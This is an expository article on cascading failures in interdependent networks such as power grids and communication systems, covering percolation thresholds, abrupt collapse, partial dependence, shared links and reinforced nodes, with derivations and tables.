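# Abrupt collapse and costly recovery in interdependent networks

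## Networks, dependence and the two claims to be tested

Interdependent networks are two or more networks whose nodes depend on each other in both directions. Aleta, Teixeira and colleagues (2026), in *Multilayer network science*, give the power grid and the internet as a prominent example. Data centres, routing hubs and servers need electricity, and modern grids need internet-based communication to operate. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled such a pair and showed that the failure of a small fraction of the nodes in one network can fragment both. The Italian blackout of 2003 inspired the model, according to Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*.

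Two claims about coupled networks matter to the people who run them. The first is that these networks collapse abruptly, with little visible decline beforehand. The second is that restoring them takes more than was lost. The two claims rest on different assumptions and need different evidence.

### Percolation on a single network

A network, or graph, is a set of nodes and a set of links that join pairs of nodes. In a power grid, the nodes are stations and substations and the links are transmission lines. The degree of a node is the number of links attached to it, and k is the average degree over all nodes.

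The simplest model of a large network is the random graph that the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied around 1960. Each pair of nodes has the same small probability of being linked, independently of all other pairs. With 10,001 nodes and a probability of 0.0004, each node has 10,000 possible partners and the average degree is 4. The degrees follow a Poisson distribution around that average, so a few nodes have nine or ten links and about 2% have none.

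A component is a set of nodes that can all reach one another along links. Newman's *Random graphs as models of networks* describes how components change at an average degree of exactly 1. Below this threshold, all components are small, and their typical size does not depend on the size of the network. Above it, one component, called the giant component, contains a fixed fraction of all the nodes. Counting outward from one node shows why. In a random graph with average degree k, a node has on average k neighbours, k² nodes at two steps and k³ at three. If k is below 1, these numbers shrink and the count soon ends, while if k is above 1, they grow until the count includes a good part of the network.

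The size of the giant component follows from a short argument. Let S be the fraction of nodes inside it. A node lies outside only if none of its links leads in. On average it has kS links that lead in, and for a Poisson distribution the chance of having none is e^(−kS). Hence

S = 1 − e^(−kS).

S = 0 always solves this equation. Whether a positive solution also exists depends on how steeply the right-hand side rises from zero. *A tutorial on networks in social systems* (2023) shows this by plotting the left-hand side as a straight line and the right-hand side as a curve with initial slope k. If k is below 1, the curve stays under the line and zero is the only solution. If k is above 1, the curve first rises above the line, then crosses it at the size of the giant component. As k decreases towards 1, that crossing point falls continuously to zero.

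Percolation is the study of how large-scale connection in a network appears or vanishes as nodes or links are added or removed. Suppose nodes fail at random in a network with average degree k, and a fraction p survives. Each survivor keeps, on average, a fraction p of its neighbours, so the average degree among the survivors is kp. The giant component disappears when kp falls to 1, so the threshold is p = 1/k. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, a review by Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), gives the same value. At an average degree of 4 the threshold is one quarter, so about three quarters of the nodes must fail before the network falls apart.

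| Nodes removed at random | Average degree among survivors | Giant component, as a share of all original nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 98% |
| 25% | 3.0 | 71% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 40% |
| 70% | 1.2 | 9% |
| 74% | 1.04 | 2% |
| 75% | 1.0 | 0% |

The decline is gradual, with no sudden jump, but it is faster than the removals alone would explain. When 70% of the nodes have been removed, more than two thirds of the remaining 30% are disconnected from the main body.

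Real networks differ from this model in ways that move the threshold. The transmission grid of the western United States has 4,941 nodes and an average degree of 2.7. Newman lists its clustering coefficient (the chance that two neighbours of a node are also neighbours of each other) as 0.080, against 0.00054 for a random graph of the same size. Many other networks have hubs, nodes with far more links than the average. Hubs help hold a network together under random failure. In some idealised cases the giant component survives the random loss of any fraction of the network short of the whole, but deliberately removing the hubs destroys it quickly. The random graph is best treated as a baseline that can be solved exactly.

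A network can stay connected and still stop working, as when a power grid remains in one piece but fails to deliver power. Percolation theory treats global connection as the minimum a system needs to function, whatever its function. Artime and colleagues adopt this assumption but caution that the size of the largest component does not always track how well a network functions. Researchers also disagree on how small the component must become before the network counts as failed, with common cut-offs ranging from 1% to 80% of the original size.

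### Connectivity links, dependency links and a cascade by hand

The links described so far are connectivity links, which join a node to the rest of its own network. A node with four of them can lose three and keep working. But if two nodes are joined by a dependency link and one fails, the other fails too, however many working neighbours it has. Dependency links often run between networks, such as from a power station to the server that controls it, but they can also join distant nodes in a single network.

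*The combined effect of connectivity and dependency links on percolation of networks* (Bashan and Havlin, 2011) describes how failures spread alternately through the two types of link. In a connectivity step, nodes fail because earlier losses have cut them off from the giant component. In a dependency step, every node that relied on a failed node fails. These losses may cut off more nodes, and the cascade stops only when a step causes no new failures.

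Five towns are enough to follow this by hand. Each town, A to E, has one power station and one communication server. The station needs control signals from the server in its own town, and the server needs electricity from that station. The two networks follow different routes:

- Power lines: A – B – C – D – E
- Data links: D – A – B – E – C

A node works only while it belongs to the largest connected group in its own network and its partner works. Because there are so few nodes, we use the largest group in place of the giant component and count a node with no working neighbour as failed. Now station A fails.

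1. Server A has no electricity and fails.
2. Stations B, C, D and E still form one chain. Among the servers, D had reached the others only through A. Server D is now alone and fails.
3. Station D has no control signals and fails.
4. Station E had reached B and C only through D. It is now alone and fails, and server E fails with it.
5. Servers B and C had reached each other only through E. Neither has a working neighbour, so both fail, and stations B and C follow.

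One breakdown has stopped all ten nodes. Without the dependency links, the power network would have lost only station A out of its five stations. The extent of the cascade also depended on the routes of the data links. If they had followed the power lines, from A to B to C to D to E, the cascade would have ended after server A, with four towns still working in both networks.

The example only illustrates the mechanism, since chains are fragile and these two were chosen to fail. Calculations are needed to determine whether large networks with many alternative routes behave the same way.

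### Continuous and discontinuous transitions

A transition is continuous if the working share of a network shrinks smoothly to zero as the losses approach a threshold, as in the table above. It is discontinuous if the working share jumps at the threshold from a finite value to zero or close to it. Physicists also call continuous transitions second-order and discontinuous ones first-order. The difference matters to operators because they can see a continuous decline while it happens. Artime and colleagues note that the more abrupt the transition, the harder it is to catch warning signals or prepare a response.

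Strictly, both terms apply only to infinitely large networks, as Battiston, Frasca and colleagues (2026) point out about real systems in *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks*. In a finite network, a jump is spread over a narrow range of losses, and within that range a given network survives or fails by chance. Buldyrev and colleagues calculated that, for coupled random networks, the width of this range is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of nodes, so a network a hundred times larger has a range one tenth as wide.

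The claim of abrupt collapse is that when two networks depend on each other strongly enough, the mutual giant component, the giant set of nodes connected in both networks at once, disappears through a discontinuous transition. Artime and colleagues report that weaker dependence makes the jump smaller and that, below a certain level, the transition becomes continuous. Bashan and Havlin also found a jump in a single random network whose nodes fail in dependent groups of two or more, which suggests that the dependency links cause it.

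### Why an abrupt collapse need not be hard to reverse

Describing recovery requires two more terms. Bistability means that a system has two stable states, here working and collapsed, under the same conditions. Hysteresis means that the system's present state depends on the path it took. A household thermostat shows both if it switches the heating on when the room cools below 19 degrees and off when the room warms above 21. At 20 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last too cold or too warm.

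For a network, hysteresis means that the threshold for recovery differs from the threshold for failure. For example, a system might collapse when it loses 40% of its nodes. Without hysteresis, it works again as soon as repairs bring the losses below 40%. With hysteresis, it might stay down until repairs bring them to 20%. The claim of costly recovery is that undoing the loss that triggered the collapse is not enough to restore the system. Slow repair is a separate problem. If a crew needs three weeks to replace a transformer, recovery is delayed, but the delay does not determine how many transformers the grid needs before it will run.

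A system can jump down and back up at the same threshold, so a jump alone does not produce such a gap. In the five-town example, only station A is damaged after the collapse, and the other nine nodes are intact but idle. What happens after engineers repair station A depends on a rule that the description of the cascade did not include.

Under one possible rule, all intact nodes switch on together, and each stays on if its partner and its network are then working. All ten nodes return to service. The outcome depends only on which nodes are intact, so recovery follows the same path as the collapse, and there is no hysteresis even though the collapse was total. The same holds for a large network with a discontinuous transition.

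Under another rule, a station can start only if its server is already running, and a server can start only if its station is already supplying power. Even after every component has been repaired, the system stays down until someone provides support from outside the loop, such as a battery for one of the servers. The wiring and the collapse are the same in both cases, so the restart rule alone determines whether the system can recover without outside support.

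The standard cascade model cannot distinguish between these rules. In the version that Battiston and colleagues describe, a node can fail during the cascade but cannot recover. That restriction is reasonable in a model of failure, but it makes the lack of recovery an assumption, not a finding about real systems. To establish hysteresis, one needs a model or an experiment that allows recovery, with one threshold measured as losses rise and another as repairs proceed. Evidence of a sudden blackout covers only the period of rising losses.

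The same distinction applies to newer infrastructure. AI agents are programs that use an AI model to take actions through tools and services over many steps. They share cloud services, models and electricity, so a fault in any of these can stop many agents at once. An abrupt mutual collapse is possible only if the infrastructure has also come to depend on the agents. Whether recovery would be costly depends on what each part needs before it can restart.

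## How two dependent networks collapse together

The five towns collapsed because each network was a thin chain. Buldyrev and colleagues investigated whether large networks with many alternative routes can collapse too, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. Most later work on the subject starts from this model, which they circulated in 2009 and published in *Nature* in 2010.

### The model and its assumptions

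Two networks, A and B, have the same number of nodes. Each node in A is paired at random with one node in B, and the two depend on each other. The cascade begins when a random share 1 − p of the nodes in A fails, which causes their partners in B to fail. Connectivity steps and dependency steps then alternate, first in A and then in B, until no more nodes fail. The nodes that still work form the mutual giant component, and P is its share of the original nodes.

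The model rests on six assumptions:

- Dependence is total. Every node has exactly one partner and no backup.
- Chance alone decides which nodes are partners, whatever their degree or location.
- The links within each network are random, and the wiring of one network is independent of the wiring of the other.
- The initial failures are random.
- A failed node never recovers.
- A node outside the giant component does not work, however many nodes it is still connected to.

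The last assumption is the strongest. A region that separates from a national power grid can sometimes keep running on its own power plants, but the model counts it as failed. *The Size of the Giant Joint Component* (Jerrum and Makai, 2019) proves that in two independently wired random networks, a group of nodes connected in both networks at once contains either one or two nodes or a finite share of the whole system, with almost nothing in between. Allowing small groups of this kind to keep working would therefore save only a few nodes.

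That reassurance depends on the two networks being wired independently. If a region's power lines and data links follow the same routes, a sizeable local group can stay connected in both networks, which makes the model too pessimistic. The model is also too pessimistic about any group that can work while connected in only one network.

### The recursion

For the calculation, suppose that a random fraction x of a network's nodes remains, and let g(x) be the share of those nodes in the giant component. The argument for a single network gives g = 1 − e^(−kxg), where k is the average degree before any damage.

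In an example with k = 4 and p = 0.62, 38% of the nodes fail at the start. The giant component of network A contains 89.0% of the surviving nodes, or 0.62 × 0.890 = 55.2% of all nodes.

Only the partners of those nodes still work in B. Because B is wired independently of A, these partners are a random sample of B's nodes, and the single-network formula applies again with x = 0.552. The giant component of B contains 84.5% of the partners, or 46.6% of all nodes in B.

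In the third stage, network A loses 15.5% of its giant component, whose nodes are not a random sample of A, so the formula does not apply directly. Buldyrev and colleagues got around this by noting that the nodes outside the giant component have already failed, so removing 15.5% of them as well would change nothing. Network A is therefore in the same state as if a single, larger random attack had left 0.62 × 0.845, or 52.4%, of its nodes. The formula then gives a giant component of 43.0%. A fourth stage, in B, leaves 41.1%.

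Every later stage works in the same way. If xₙ is the fraction that the equivalent random attack leaves at one stage, then the next stage has

xₙ₊₁ = p g(xₙ), starting from x₀ = p,

and the working share at each stage is xₙ g(xₙ). The cascade ends when x stops changing, which means x = p g(x). The working share is then P = x g(x) = p g(x)². Since g = 1 − e^(−kxg) and xg is now equal to P, this becomes

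P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

Son, Bizhani and colleagues (2011), in *Percolation Theory on Interdependent Networks Based on Epidemic Spreading*, reached the same result without following a cascade. They merged each dependent pair into one node with two sets of links. A merged node belongs to the mutual giant component if it survived the initial attack, has at least one link into that component in network A, and has at least one in network B. The first condition holds with probability p and each of the others with probability 1 − e^(−kP). Multiplying the three probabilities gives P = p(1 − e^(−kP))². This differs from the formula for a single network only in the square, which appears because a node needs a connection in both networks.

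### Why the solution vanishes at a finite size

As with a single network, the solutions lie where the right-hand side of the equation, plotted against P, meets the diagonal. The curve has a slope of kp at P = 0 for one network, but a slope of zero there for two. Sharabi, Bashan and colleagues (2026) use the same construction in *Percolation on interdependent one-dimensional long-range networks* and describe its consequences. The curve starts below the diagonal and can meet it again only at a finite value of P. With light damage, it crosses the diagonal twice. The upper crossing is the working state that the cascade reaches, while the lower one is unstable, so the iteration moves away from it. As p falls, the curve sinks and the two crossings approach each other until they merge at the threshold, where the curve just touches the diagonal. With slightly more damage, the curve stays below the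 diagonal for all P above zero, and the only remaining solution is P = 0.

The flat start means that a very small mutual giant component cannot sustain itself. Suppose the component held only 1% of all nodes, in networks with an average degree of 4 and no initial damage. A node would have about a 4% chance of a link into it in one network, but only about a 0.15% chance of links into it in both, which is too low to sustain a component of 1%. A mutual giant component has to be large to exist at all, so it cannot shrink smoothly to nothing.

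The threshold follows from a short calculation. With y = kP, the equation becomes

kp = y / (1 − e^(−y))².

The right-hand side is large when y is small, large again when y is large, and has a minimum in between. Setting its derivative to zero gives e^y = 1 + 2y, which has the solution y = 1.2564. The minimum is then kp = 2.4554. If kp is smaller than this, no positive solution exists. Hence

p_c = 2.4554/k,

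and at this point P falls from 1.2564/k to zero. For a single network the corresponding expression is y / (1 − e^(−y)). Its lowest value is 1, which it approaches only as y goes to zero, so the giant component has already shrunk away when the threshold arrives.

With an average degree of 4, the threshold is p = 0.614, so the pair collapses after losing 38.6% of its nodes, about half the 75% needed to collapse a single network.

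| Nodes removed at random | Giant component of a single network | Mutual giant component of two networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 96% |
| 25% | 71% | 64% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 38.6% (threshold) | 54% | 31%, then 0% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |

This derivation treats the networks as infinitely large and ignores loops. However, the mathematician Michael Molloy proved that the collapse in this model is abrupt when the networks have equal average degrees, and Jerrum and Makai used a different method to extend the result to unequal average degrees. In a pair with no initial damage and an average degree below 2.4554, the largest mutual group has at most two nodes. Just above that value, it contains about 51% of all nodes.

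At the point of collapse, each network would still hold together on its own. In the recursion, the damage to each is then equivalent to a random attack that leaves the survivors with an average degree of 1.76, well above the value of 1 at which a single network falls apart. Zhou, Bashan and colleagues (2012), in *Simultaneous first and second order percolation transitions in interdependent networks*, found the same in simulations. With an average degree of 5, the cascades lingered where the equivalent attack had left about 35% of the nodes, while a single network of that kind survives until only 20% are left. An operator who checked only whether one network was still connected would see no sign that the pair was close to collapse.

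The mutual giant component itself does give some warning. *Avalanche Collapse of Interdependent Networks* (Baxter, Dorogovtsev and colleagues, 2012) showed that its size above the threshold exceeds its size at the jump by an amount proportional to √(p − p_c). A square root is steepest at its starting point, so the component shrinks faster as the threshold approaches. With k = 4, the last percentage point of removals before the threshold shrinks it from 39% to 31% of all nodes. Single failures also do more damage. In an intact pair, one more random failure removes an average of 1.2 nodes from the component. Once 38% of the nodes have gone, the average is nearly five, and it grows without limit as the threshold approaches.

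Physicists call such a change a mixed-order transition, meaning a jump preceded by the power-law scaling typical of continuous transitions. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2015), in *Hybrid Phase Transition into an Absorbing State*, found two further signs of it in simulations. At the transition, the size of the component fluctuates without limit between samples, and the sizes of cascades that stop short of collapse follow a power law. All these signs appear only on the working side. Baxter and colleagues found no comparable precursor on the collapsed side before a mutual giant component appears.

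### Two attacks that differ by two percentage points

You can also use the equation to calculate a cascade by hand, by starting with P = p, putting this into the right-hand side, and using the result as the next P. In each round, a node stays in only if it still has a working neighbour in each network. These rounds are cruder than the stages of the recursion, which find a whole giant component each time, but they lead to the same end state. The table compares initial losses of 38% and 40%, again for an average degree of 4.

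| Round | P after losing 38% (p = 0.62) | P after losing 40% (p = 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.620 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.521 | 0.496 |
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.446 |
| 5 | 0.418 | 0.377 |
| 10 | 0.389 | 0.326 |
| 15 | 0.378 | 0.291 |
| 20 | 0.373 | 0.250 |
| 25 | 0.371 | 0.182 |
| 30 | 0.370 | 0.036 |
| 33 | 0.370 | 0.000 |

The two columns are similar for the first five rounds. The first then settles at about 0.37. The second nearly levels off between rounds 10 and 16, when it loses only about 0.7 percentage points per round. After that the losses grow again, and nearly a fifth of the network disappears in the last eight rounds, so a slowing cascade doesn't necessarily mean that it is about to stop.

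### Why cascades lengthen near the threshold

The slow stretch in the second column comes from a narrow gap between the curve and the diagonal, which no longer touch just below the threshold. Each round lowers P by the vertical distance between the two, so the steps through the gap are tiny. Near its narrowest point, the gap is a small constant, proportional to p_c − p, plus a term that grows with the square of the distance from that point. Buldyrev and colleagues added up the steps through such a gap and found that the number of rounds grows as 1/√(p_c − p).

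For k = 4, this approximation gives 34 rounds at p = 0.60, close to the 33 in the table, 64 at p = 0.61 and 137 at p = 0.613. Above the threshold, the cascade also lengthens as p approaches p_c, because it converges slowly to a crossing where the curve and the diagonal are almost parallel. The number of rounds there grows as ln N/√(p − p_c), where N is the number of nodes, because the process stops once a round would remove less than one node.

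Near the threshold, each failed node causes about one other to fail on average, so the cascade continues for many rounds without growing or dying out.

In finite networks, whether the system collapses near the threshold depends partly on chance. Buldyrev and colleagues simulated pairs of networks with 128,000 nodes each, with kp set to 2.45, slightly below the critical 2.4554. The theory for infinite networks predicts collapse every time at this value. The simulations matched the theory closely in the early stages, but later some runs settled on a mutual giant component while others fragmented completely.

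The spread comes partly from the initial damage. If each of 10,000 nodes fails independently with a probability of 39%, the share that fails varies between runs with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. With 400 nodes, the standard deviation is 2.4 points, which is more than the difference between the two columns of the table. The average over many runs then shows a smooth slope, even though almost every run ends with either a large working component or nothing.

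Finite size also limits the length of the cascades. A typical sample's threshold differs from the theoretical one by about 1/√N, and substituting this difference for p_c − p in 1/√(p_c − p) gives a number of rounds proportional to N^(1/4). Zhou and colleagues found each sample's own threshold by removing nodes one at a time until the sample collapsed. At that threshold, the number of rounds grows as N^(1/3). The two results are consistent because most samples at the theoretical threshold are some distance from their own.

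A small number of failures can then decide whether a critical pair survives. In *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks*, Dilmoney, Gross and colleagues (2025) calculated the chance that a given number of failures brings down a pair that is exactly at its threshold. The chance depends on the number of failures cubed, divided by N. In networks of a million nodes, about a hundred failures, or 0.01% of the nodes, are enough to make the outcome seriously uncertain.

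### Why hubs stop protecting the network

Hubs help a single network withstand random failure, but Buldyrev and colleagues found that they make coupled networks more vulnerable to it. The team compared pairs of networks with an average degree of 4, ranging from random regular networks, in which every node has exactly four links, to networks whose degrees follow a power law. Pairs with broader degree distributions withstood less damage.

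Two of these cases are easy to calculate, using the equations that Son and colleagues give for any degree distribution:

| Degrees, with an average of 4 | Threshold p for one network | Threshold p for two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Every node has exactly 4 links | 0.333 | 0.585 |
| Poisson distribution | 0.250 | 0.614 |

A lower threshold means a more robust system. A single Poisson network is more robust than a single regular network, but a dependent pair of regular networks is more robust than a dependent pair of Poisson networks. Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2011) found in *Robustness of a Tree-like Network of Interdependent Networks* that regular networks keep this advantage when more than two depend on each other.

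Hubs are vulnerable through their partners in the other network. Suppose each link has a 50% chance of leading to the mutual giant component. A hub with 50 links is then practically certain to be connected in its own network, but its partner is a random node that may have only one or two links. With two links, the partner has a 75% chance of being connected, and with one link, 50%. If the partner fails, the hub fails too, and all 50 of its neighbours lose a link. A broader distribution of links with the same average also has more nodes with few links to offset the hubs, so weak partners are more common in networks with larger hubs.

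The contrast is sharpest for power-law networks, in which the share of nodes with degree d is proportional to d^(−γ). If the exponent γ is 3 or less, a very large single network keeps a giant component after random loss of any fraction of its nodes short of all of them. Baxter and colleagues showed that a dependent pair, by contrast, has a threshold above zero until both exponents fall to 2, and that its collapse remains discontinuous. But the jump can be tiny. For two networks with an exponent of 2.1, their approximation gives a threshold of about p = 0.24 and a jump of roughly four millionths of the nodes. They warn that researchers could easily mistake this for a continuous transition in an experiment or simulation.

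The reversal depends on comparing networks with equal average degree and on assigning dependency partners at random. When Baxter and colleagues held the minimum degree fixed instead, broader distributions lowered the threshold in their calculations, because the added hubs also raised the average degree. *Recent progress on cascading failures and recovery in interdependent networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that pairing high-degree nodes with each other lowers the threshold under random failure, while pairing hubs with poorly connected nodes raises it. In real infrastructure, a major substation may well depend on a major control centre, so the result for random partners should not be applied without checking which nodes depend on which.

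If networks A and B have different average degrees, a and b, the equation becomes P = p(1 − e^(−aP))(1 − e^(−bP)). When a stays at 4 and b rises from 4 to 8, the threshold falls from 0.614 to 0.454 and the jump shrinks from 31% to 22% of the nodes. Havlin and colleagues note that both keep falling as the degrees become more unequal, until the system behaves like a single network. Adding links to B can therefore lower the threshold towards 1/a, the value for A alone, but not below it.

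### More than two networks

Power, communications, water, fuel and transport can all depend on one another. Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness of a Network of Networks*, extended the equation to n random networks with the same average degree:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))ⁿ.

A node now needs a connection in each of the n networks, so the exponent rises from 2 to n. The collapse is continuous for n = 1 and abrupt for every larger n. The threshold condition becomes e^y = 1 + ny, which gives the following values for an average degree of 4.

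| Number of networks | Random loss that causes collapse | Mutual giant component just before collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0% |
| 2 | 38.6% | 31% |
| 3 | 22.8% | 48% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 58% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 67% |

Six such networks have no mutual giant component even before damage. To have one, they would need an average degree of at least 4.07, compared with 2.4554 for two networks and 1 for a single network.

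The pattern of dependence matters only if it contains loops. Without loops, five networks have the same threshold whether they form a chain or a star. In a loop with random partners, the system collapses at once. A node in A may depend on one in B, which depends on one in C, which depends on a different node in A, and so on. These dependencies pass through a large part of the system before returning to the starting node, so a few failures bring down nearly everything, even without any loss of connectivity. If the dependencies instead return to the starting node after one circuit, the formula above applies again.

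These results assume that every dependence is total. *Percolation of a general network of networks* (2013) considers networks that each depend partly on the same number of others. The threshold then depends only on the number and strength of each network's direct dependencies, not on how many networks there are overall.

The formula for n networks also assumes that a node needs all of them, so adding a network can only add risk. This fits a server that needs both electricity and cooling, but not a city that builds a metro alongside its buses, where the metro offers an alternative. Battiston and colleagues describe a variant by Filippo Radicchi and Ginestra Bianconi in which two nodes need to be mutually connected in only two of the networks. With two networks this is the original model, but each network after the second makes the system more robust.

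## When the collapse becomes gradual

In the fully dependent model, the mutual giant component disappears in a jump because a small one cannot sustain itself. The jump shrinks or vanishes if small working groups can survive. Nodes that need no partner help them survive, as do links that run in parallel in both networks, hubs that depend on other hubs, and local backups. Extra links between the networks also make the pair more robust, but they can make the jump worse.

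### Partial dependence

Many nodes in real networks can work without the other network. Havlin and colleagues give the example of communication servers with emergency power supplies. In *Interdependent networks*, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) let only a share of the nodes in each network depend on the other and worked out how large that share must be for the collapse to be abrupt.

The case with the same share q in both networks is the easiest to follow, in the form that Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Eradicating Catastrophic Collapse in Interdependent Networks via Reinforced Nodes*, give. Random failures now strike both networks independently and leave a share p of the nodes in each. A node works if it meets three conditions: it survived, it has a link into the working part of its own network, and it either needs no partner or has a partner that survived and is connected too.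 For random networks with average degree k, the working share P of each network satisfies

P = p(1 − e^(−kP)) × [1 − q + qp(1 − e^(−kP))].

When P is small, the right-hand side is close to kp(1 − q)P, so the curve starts flat only when q = 1. The factor kp(1 − q) is the average number of surviving, independent neighbours per node. As long as it exceeds 1, the independent nodes stay connected by themselves, and a small working component can exist. A continuous transition would occur where the factor falls to 1.

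The dependent nodes decide whether the system gets that far smoothly. They add a term that grows with the square of P and bends the curve upwards. If this bend is strong enough, a large component survives beyond the point where a small one could exist, and it then has nothing to shrink into. The two regimes meet where k(1 − q)² = 2q, which gives a critical share of

q_c = (1 + k − √(2k + 1))/k.

For an average degree of 4, the critical share is exactly one half. It rises to 64% for an average degree of 10, so denser networks tolerate more dependence before the collapse becomes abrupt. Solving the equation for k = 4 gives these thresholds:

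| Share of nodes that depend on the other network | Random loss from each network at the threshold | Working share just before the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7% | 31% |
| 80% | 29.2% | 23% |
| 60% | 41.2% | 10% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0% |
| 25% | 66.7% | 0% |
| 0% | 75.0% | 0% |

The first row matches the earlier threshold of 38.6%, because 38.6% of the pairs lose at least one member when each network independently loses 21.7% of its nodes.

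Dependence between two networks is often unequal. Parshani and colleagues calculated that if every node in B depends on A, and the two networks have the same average degree, the collapse is already abrupt when more than 20.8% of the nodes in A depend on B. This threshold is the same for any average degree, provided the networks are dense enough. At exactly the threshold, with an average degree of 3, network B shrinks gradually to nothing as initial failures reach 39% of A's nodes, while 26% of A still works.

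Parshani and colleagues also simulated pairs of networks in which each network had 800,000 nodes and an average degree of 2.5. When 70% of A's nodes and 60% of B's depended on the other network, the giant component near the threshold stayed at a plateau during the cascade and then shrank suddenly. With 20% of A's nodes and 75% of B's dependent, it shrank gradually without a plateau. Failures passed back and forth between the networks in both cases, so a cascade alone is not evidence of an abrupt transition.

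These critical shares apply to random networks. *Percolation of Partially Interdependent Scale-free Networks* (2012) reports that power-law networks have an intermediate regime in which the giant component first drops sharply and then shrinks smoothly to zero. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) reports a critical share of zero for coupled lattices, where links join only near neighbours.

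### Links that both networks share

Power lines and data cables often follow the same routes. If two towns have both a power line and a data link between them, we call this a shared link. Radicchi (2015), in *Percolation in real interdependent networks*, splits a coupled pair into three separate graphs: the shared links, the links found only in A, and the links found only in B. A surviving node can join the mutual component in two ways. It can have a shared link into the component, or it can have one link of each unshared kind. If S, R_A and R_B are the chances of having at least one link of each kind into the component, the node belongs to it with probability

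p[S + (1 − S)R_A R_B].

For a small component, S is proportional to its size, while R_A R_B is proportional to the square of its size. Shared links therefore make the two networks behave like a single network, and unshared links produce the jump.

Radicchi tested this by using the same 10,000-node network for both A and B, so that every link was shared, and then swapping the labels of randomly chosen nodes in B. The transition was continuous with few swaps, abrupt with many, and a mixture of the two in between.

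The method takes the actual lists of links as its input, so Radicchi could apply it to real networks. The first dataset covered human proteins, with three kinds of interaction, and the second covered the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, with three kinds of synapse. Pairing the kinds within each dataset gave six coupled networks, all with continuous transitions. Shared links made up less than 10% of the connections in five of the six, and Radicchi attributes the continuous transitions to the quality of these links rather than their number. The third dataset was the US domestic routes of Delta, American and United in January 2014. Each pair of airlines showed a jump, but a smaller one than in random networks, because shared routes connect all the major airports.

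However, the theory checks one node at a time, so it can wrongly reject nodes that support each other. Suppose towns D and E have a shared link, D also has a power line to the main grid, and E also has a data link to the main network. Together, they are connected in both networks. But the theory rejects both, since D can get data only through E, and E can get power only through D. *Link overlap, viability, and mutual percolation in multiplex networks* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2014) showed that equations based on this node-by-node rule wrongly predict a continuous transition for some random networks. The paper corrected the error by treating each cluster of nodes held together by shared links as one large node. The transition then stays abrupt unless all links are shared. *Message passing theory for percolation models on multiplex networks with link overlap* (Cellai, Dorogovtsev and Bianconi,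 2016) reached the same conclusion for any number of networks.

The jump persists because the shared links stop holding the whole system together before it collapses. Once each node has fewer than one surviving shared link on average, these links connect only small clusters. The clusters then need unshared links in both networks to stay connected to one another, so the system still collapses abruptly, as it does when individual nodes have no shared links.

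Sharing links still helps a great deal. In random networks with an average degree of 4, Min and colleagues' equation puts the collapse at 61% random loss if half of the links are shared, compared with 38.6% if none are. With half shared, the jump is about 4% of the nodes instead of 31%.

A jump that small would be easy to miss in Radicchi's biological networks. Direct simulations of these networks agreed with the equations, but the worm has only about 300 neurons, so a 4% jump would involve about 12 of them. The tests also examined only the wiring and assumed that a node needs both kinds of connection, whereas an airport that loses all its Delta flights can still operate with United's. The results show that real networks can be wired in a way that would soften a collapse if their nodes needed both kinds of connection.

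When Min and colleagues removed links at random, losing shared links did much more damage than losing unshared ones, and cutting a shared link in only one network was almost as harmful as cutting it in both. If a power line and a data cable lie in the same trench, a single accident can cut both, a possibility that the models of random node failure leave out.

### Hubs that depend on hubs

When partners are assigned at random, a hub often depends on a node with few links. If it depends on another hub instead, both are almost certain to stay connected. Poorly connected nodes still fail, but they mostly bring down others like them, which few neighbours rely on.

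Buldyrev, Shere and Cwilich (2010), in *Interdependent networks with correlated degrees of mutually dependent nodes*, solved the extreme case in which partners always have the same number of links. Such a pair of networks withstands more damage than a pair with random partners, except in regular networks, where all nodes already have the same degree. For random networks with an average degree of 4, their equations give a collapse at 48.6% loss instead of 38.6%, and a jump of 23% of the nodes instead of 31%. Without any initial damage, the lowest average degree at which a mutual giant component exists falls from 2.455 to 1.707.

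Broad degree distributions also become an advantage again, as they are in a single network. When the average degree is 3 and each node depends on a node of equal degree, a pair of regular networks collapses after losing 24% of its nodes, a pair of Poisson networks after losing 35%, and a pair of power-law networks with an exponent of 3 after losing about 65%.

The jump disappears altogether only if the variance of the degrees is infinite, which happens in power-law networks with an exponent of 3 or less. This result is an idealisation, because the largest hub in a real network has a limited number of links, so the variance is finite. *Correlated network of networks enhances robustness against catastrophic failures* (Min and Zheng, 2017) also removes the abrupt collapse in a related model, but only when hubs carry most of the connections between the networks and those connections run from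 hub to hub.

### Backups that keep small groups running

The models so far treat every group outside the giant component as failed. Yuan and colleagues relaxed this assumption by adding reinforced nodes, which keep themselves and their connected neighbours running when cut off from the rest of their network. A district with its own power plant is an example.

A reinforced node can still fail if the partner it depends on fails, unlike a source node, which works without support from others. A battery in a server room is a different kind of backup because it frees the server from the power grid and so lowers the share q of dependent nodes.

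Let ρ be the share of nodes in each network that are reinforced, chosen at random. If every node has a partner, the equation becomes

P = p²[1 − (1 − ρ)e^(−kP)]².

With y = kP, the condition for a jump changes from e^y = 1 + 2y to

e^y = (1 − ρ)(1 + 2y).

Without reinforced nodes, the two sides meet at y = 1.2564, the point of collapse. Increasing ρ lowers the right-hand side until it only touches the left, at y = 1/2. This happens at

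ρ = 1 − e^(1/2)/2 = 0.1756.

If a larger share of the nodes is reinforced, the two sides never meet and there is no jump. The condition does not depend on the average degree, so reinforcing 17.56% of the nodes is enough to prevent the jump in two random networks of any density.

The figure is an upper bound for such pairs because total dependence is the worst case. With an average degree of 4, the required share falls to 6.9% if 80% of the nodes are dependent, and to 0.5% if 60% are. Adding networks raises the required share. Three fully dependent random networks need 35% of their nodes reinforced, and five need 55%.

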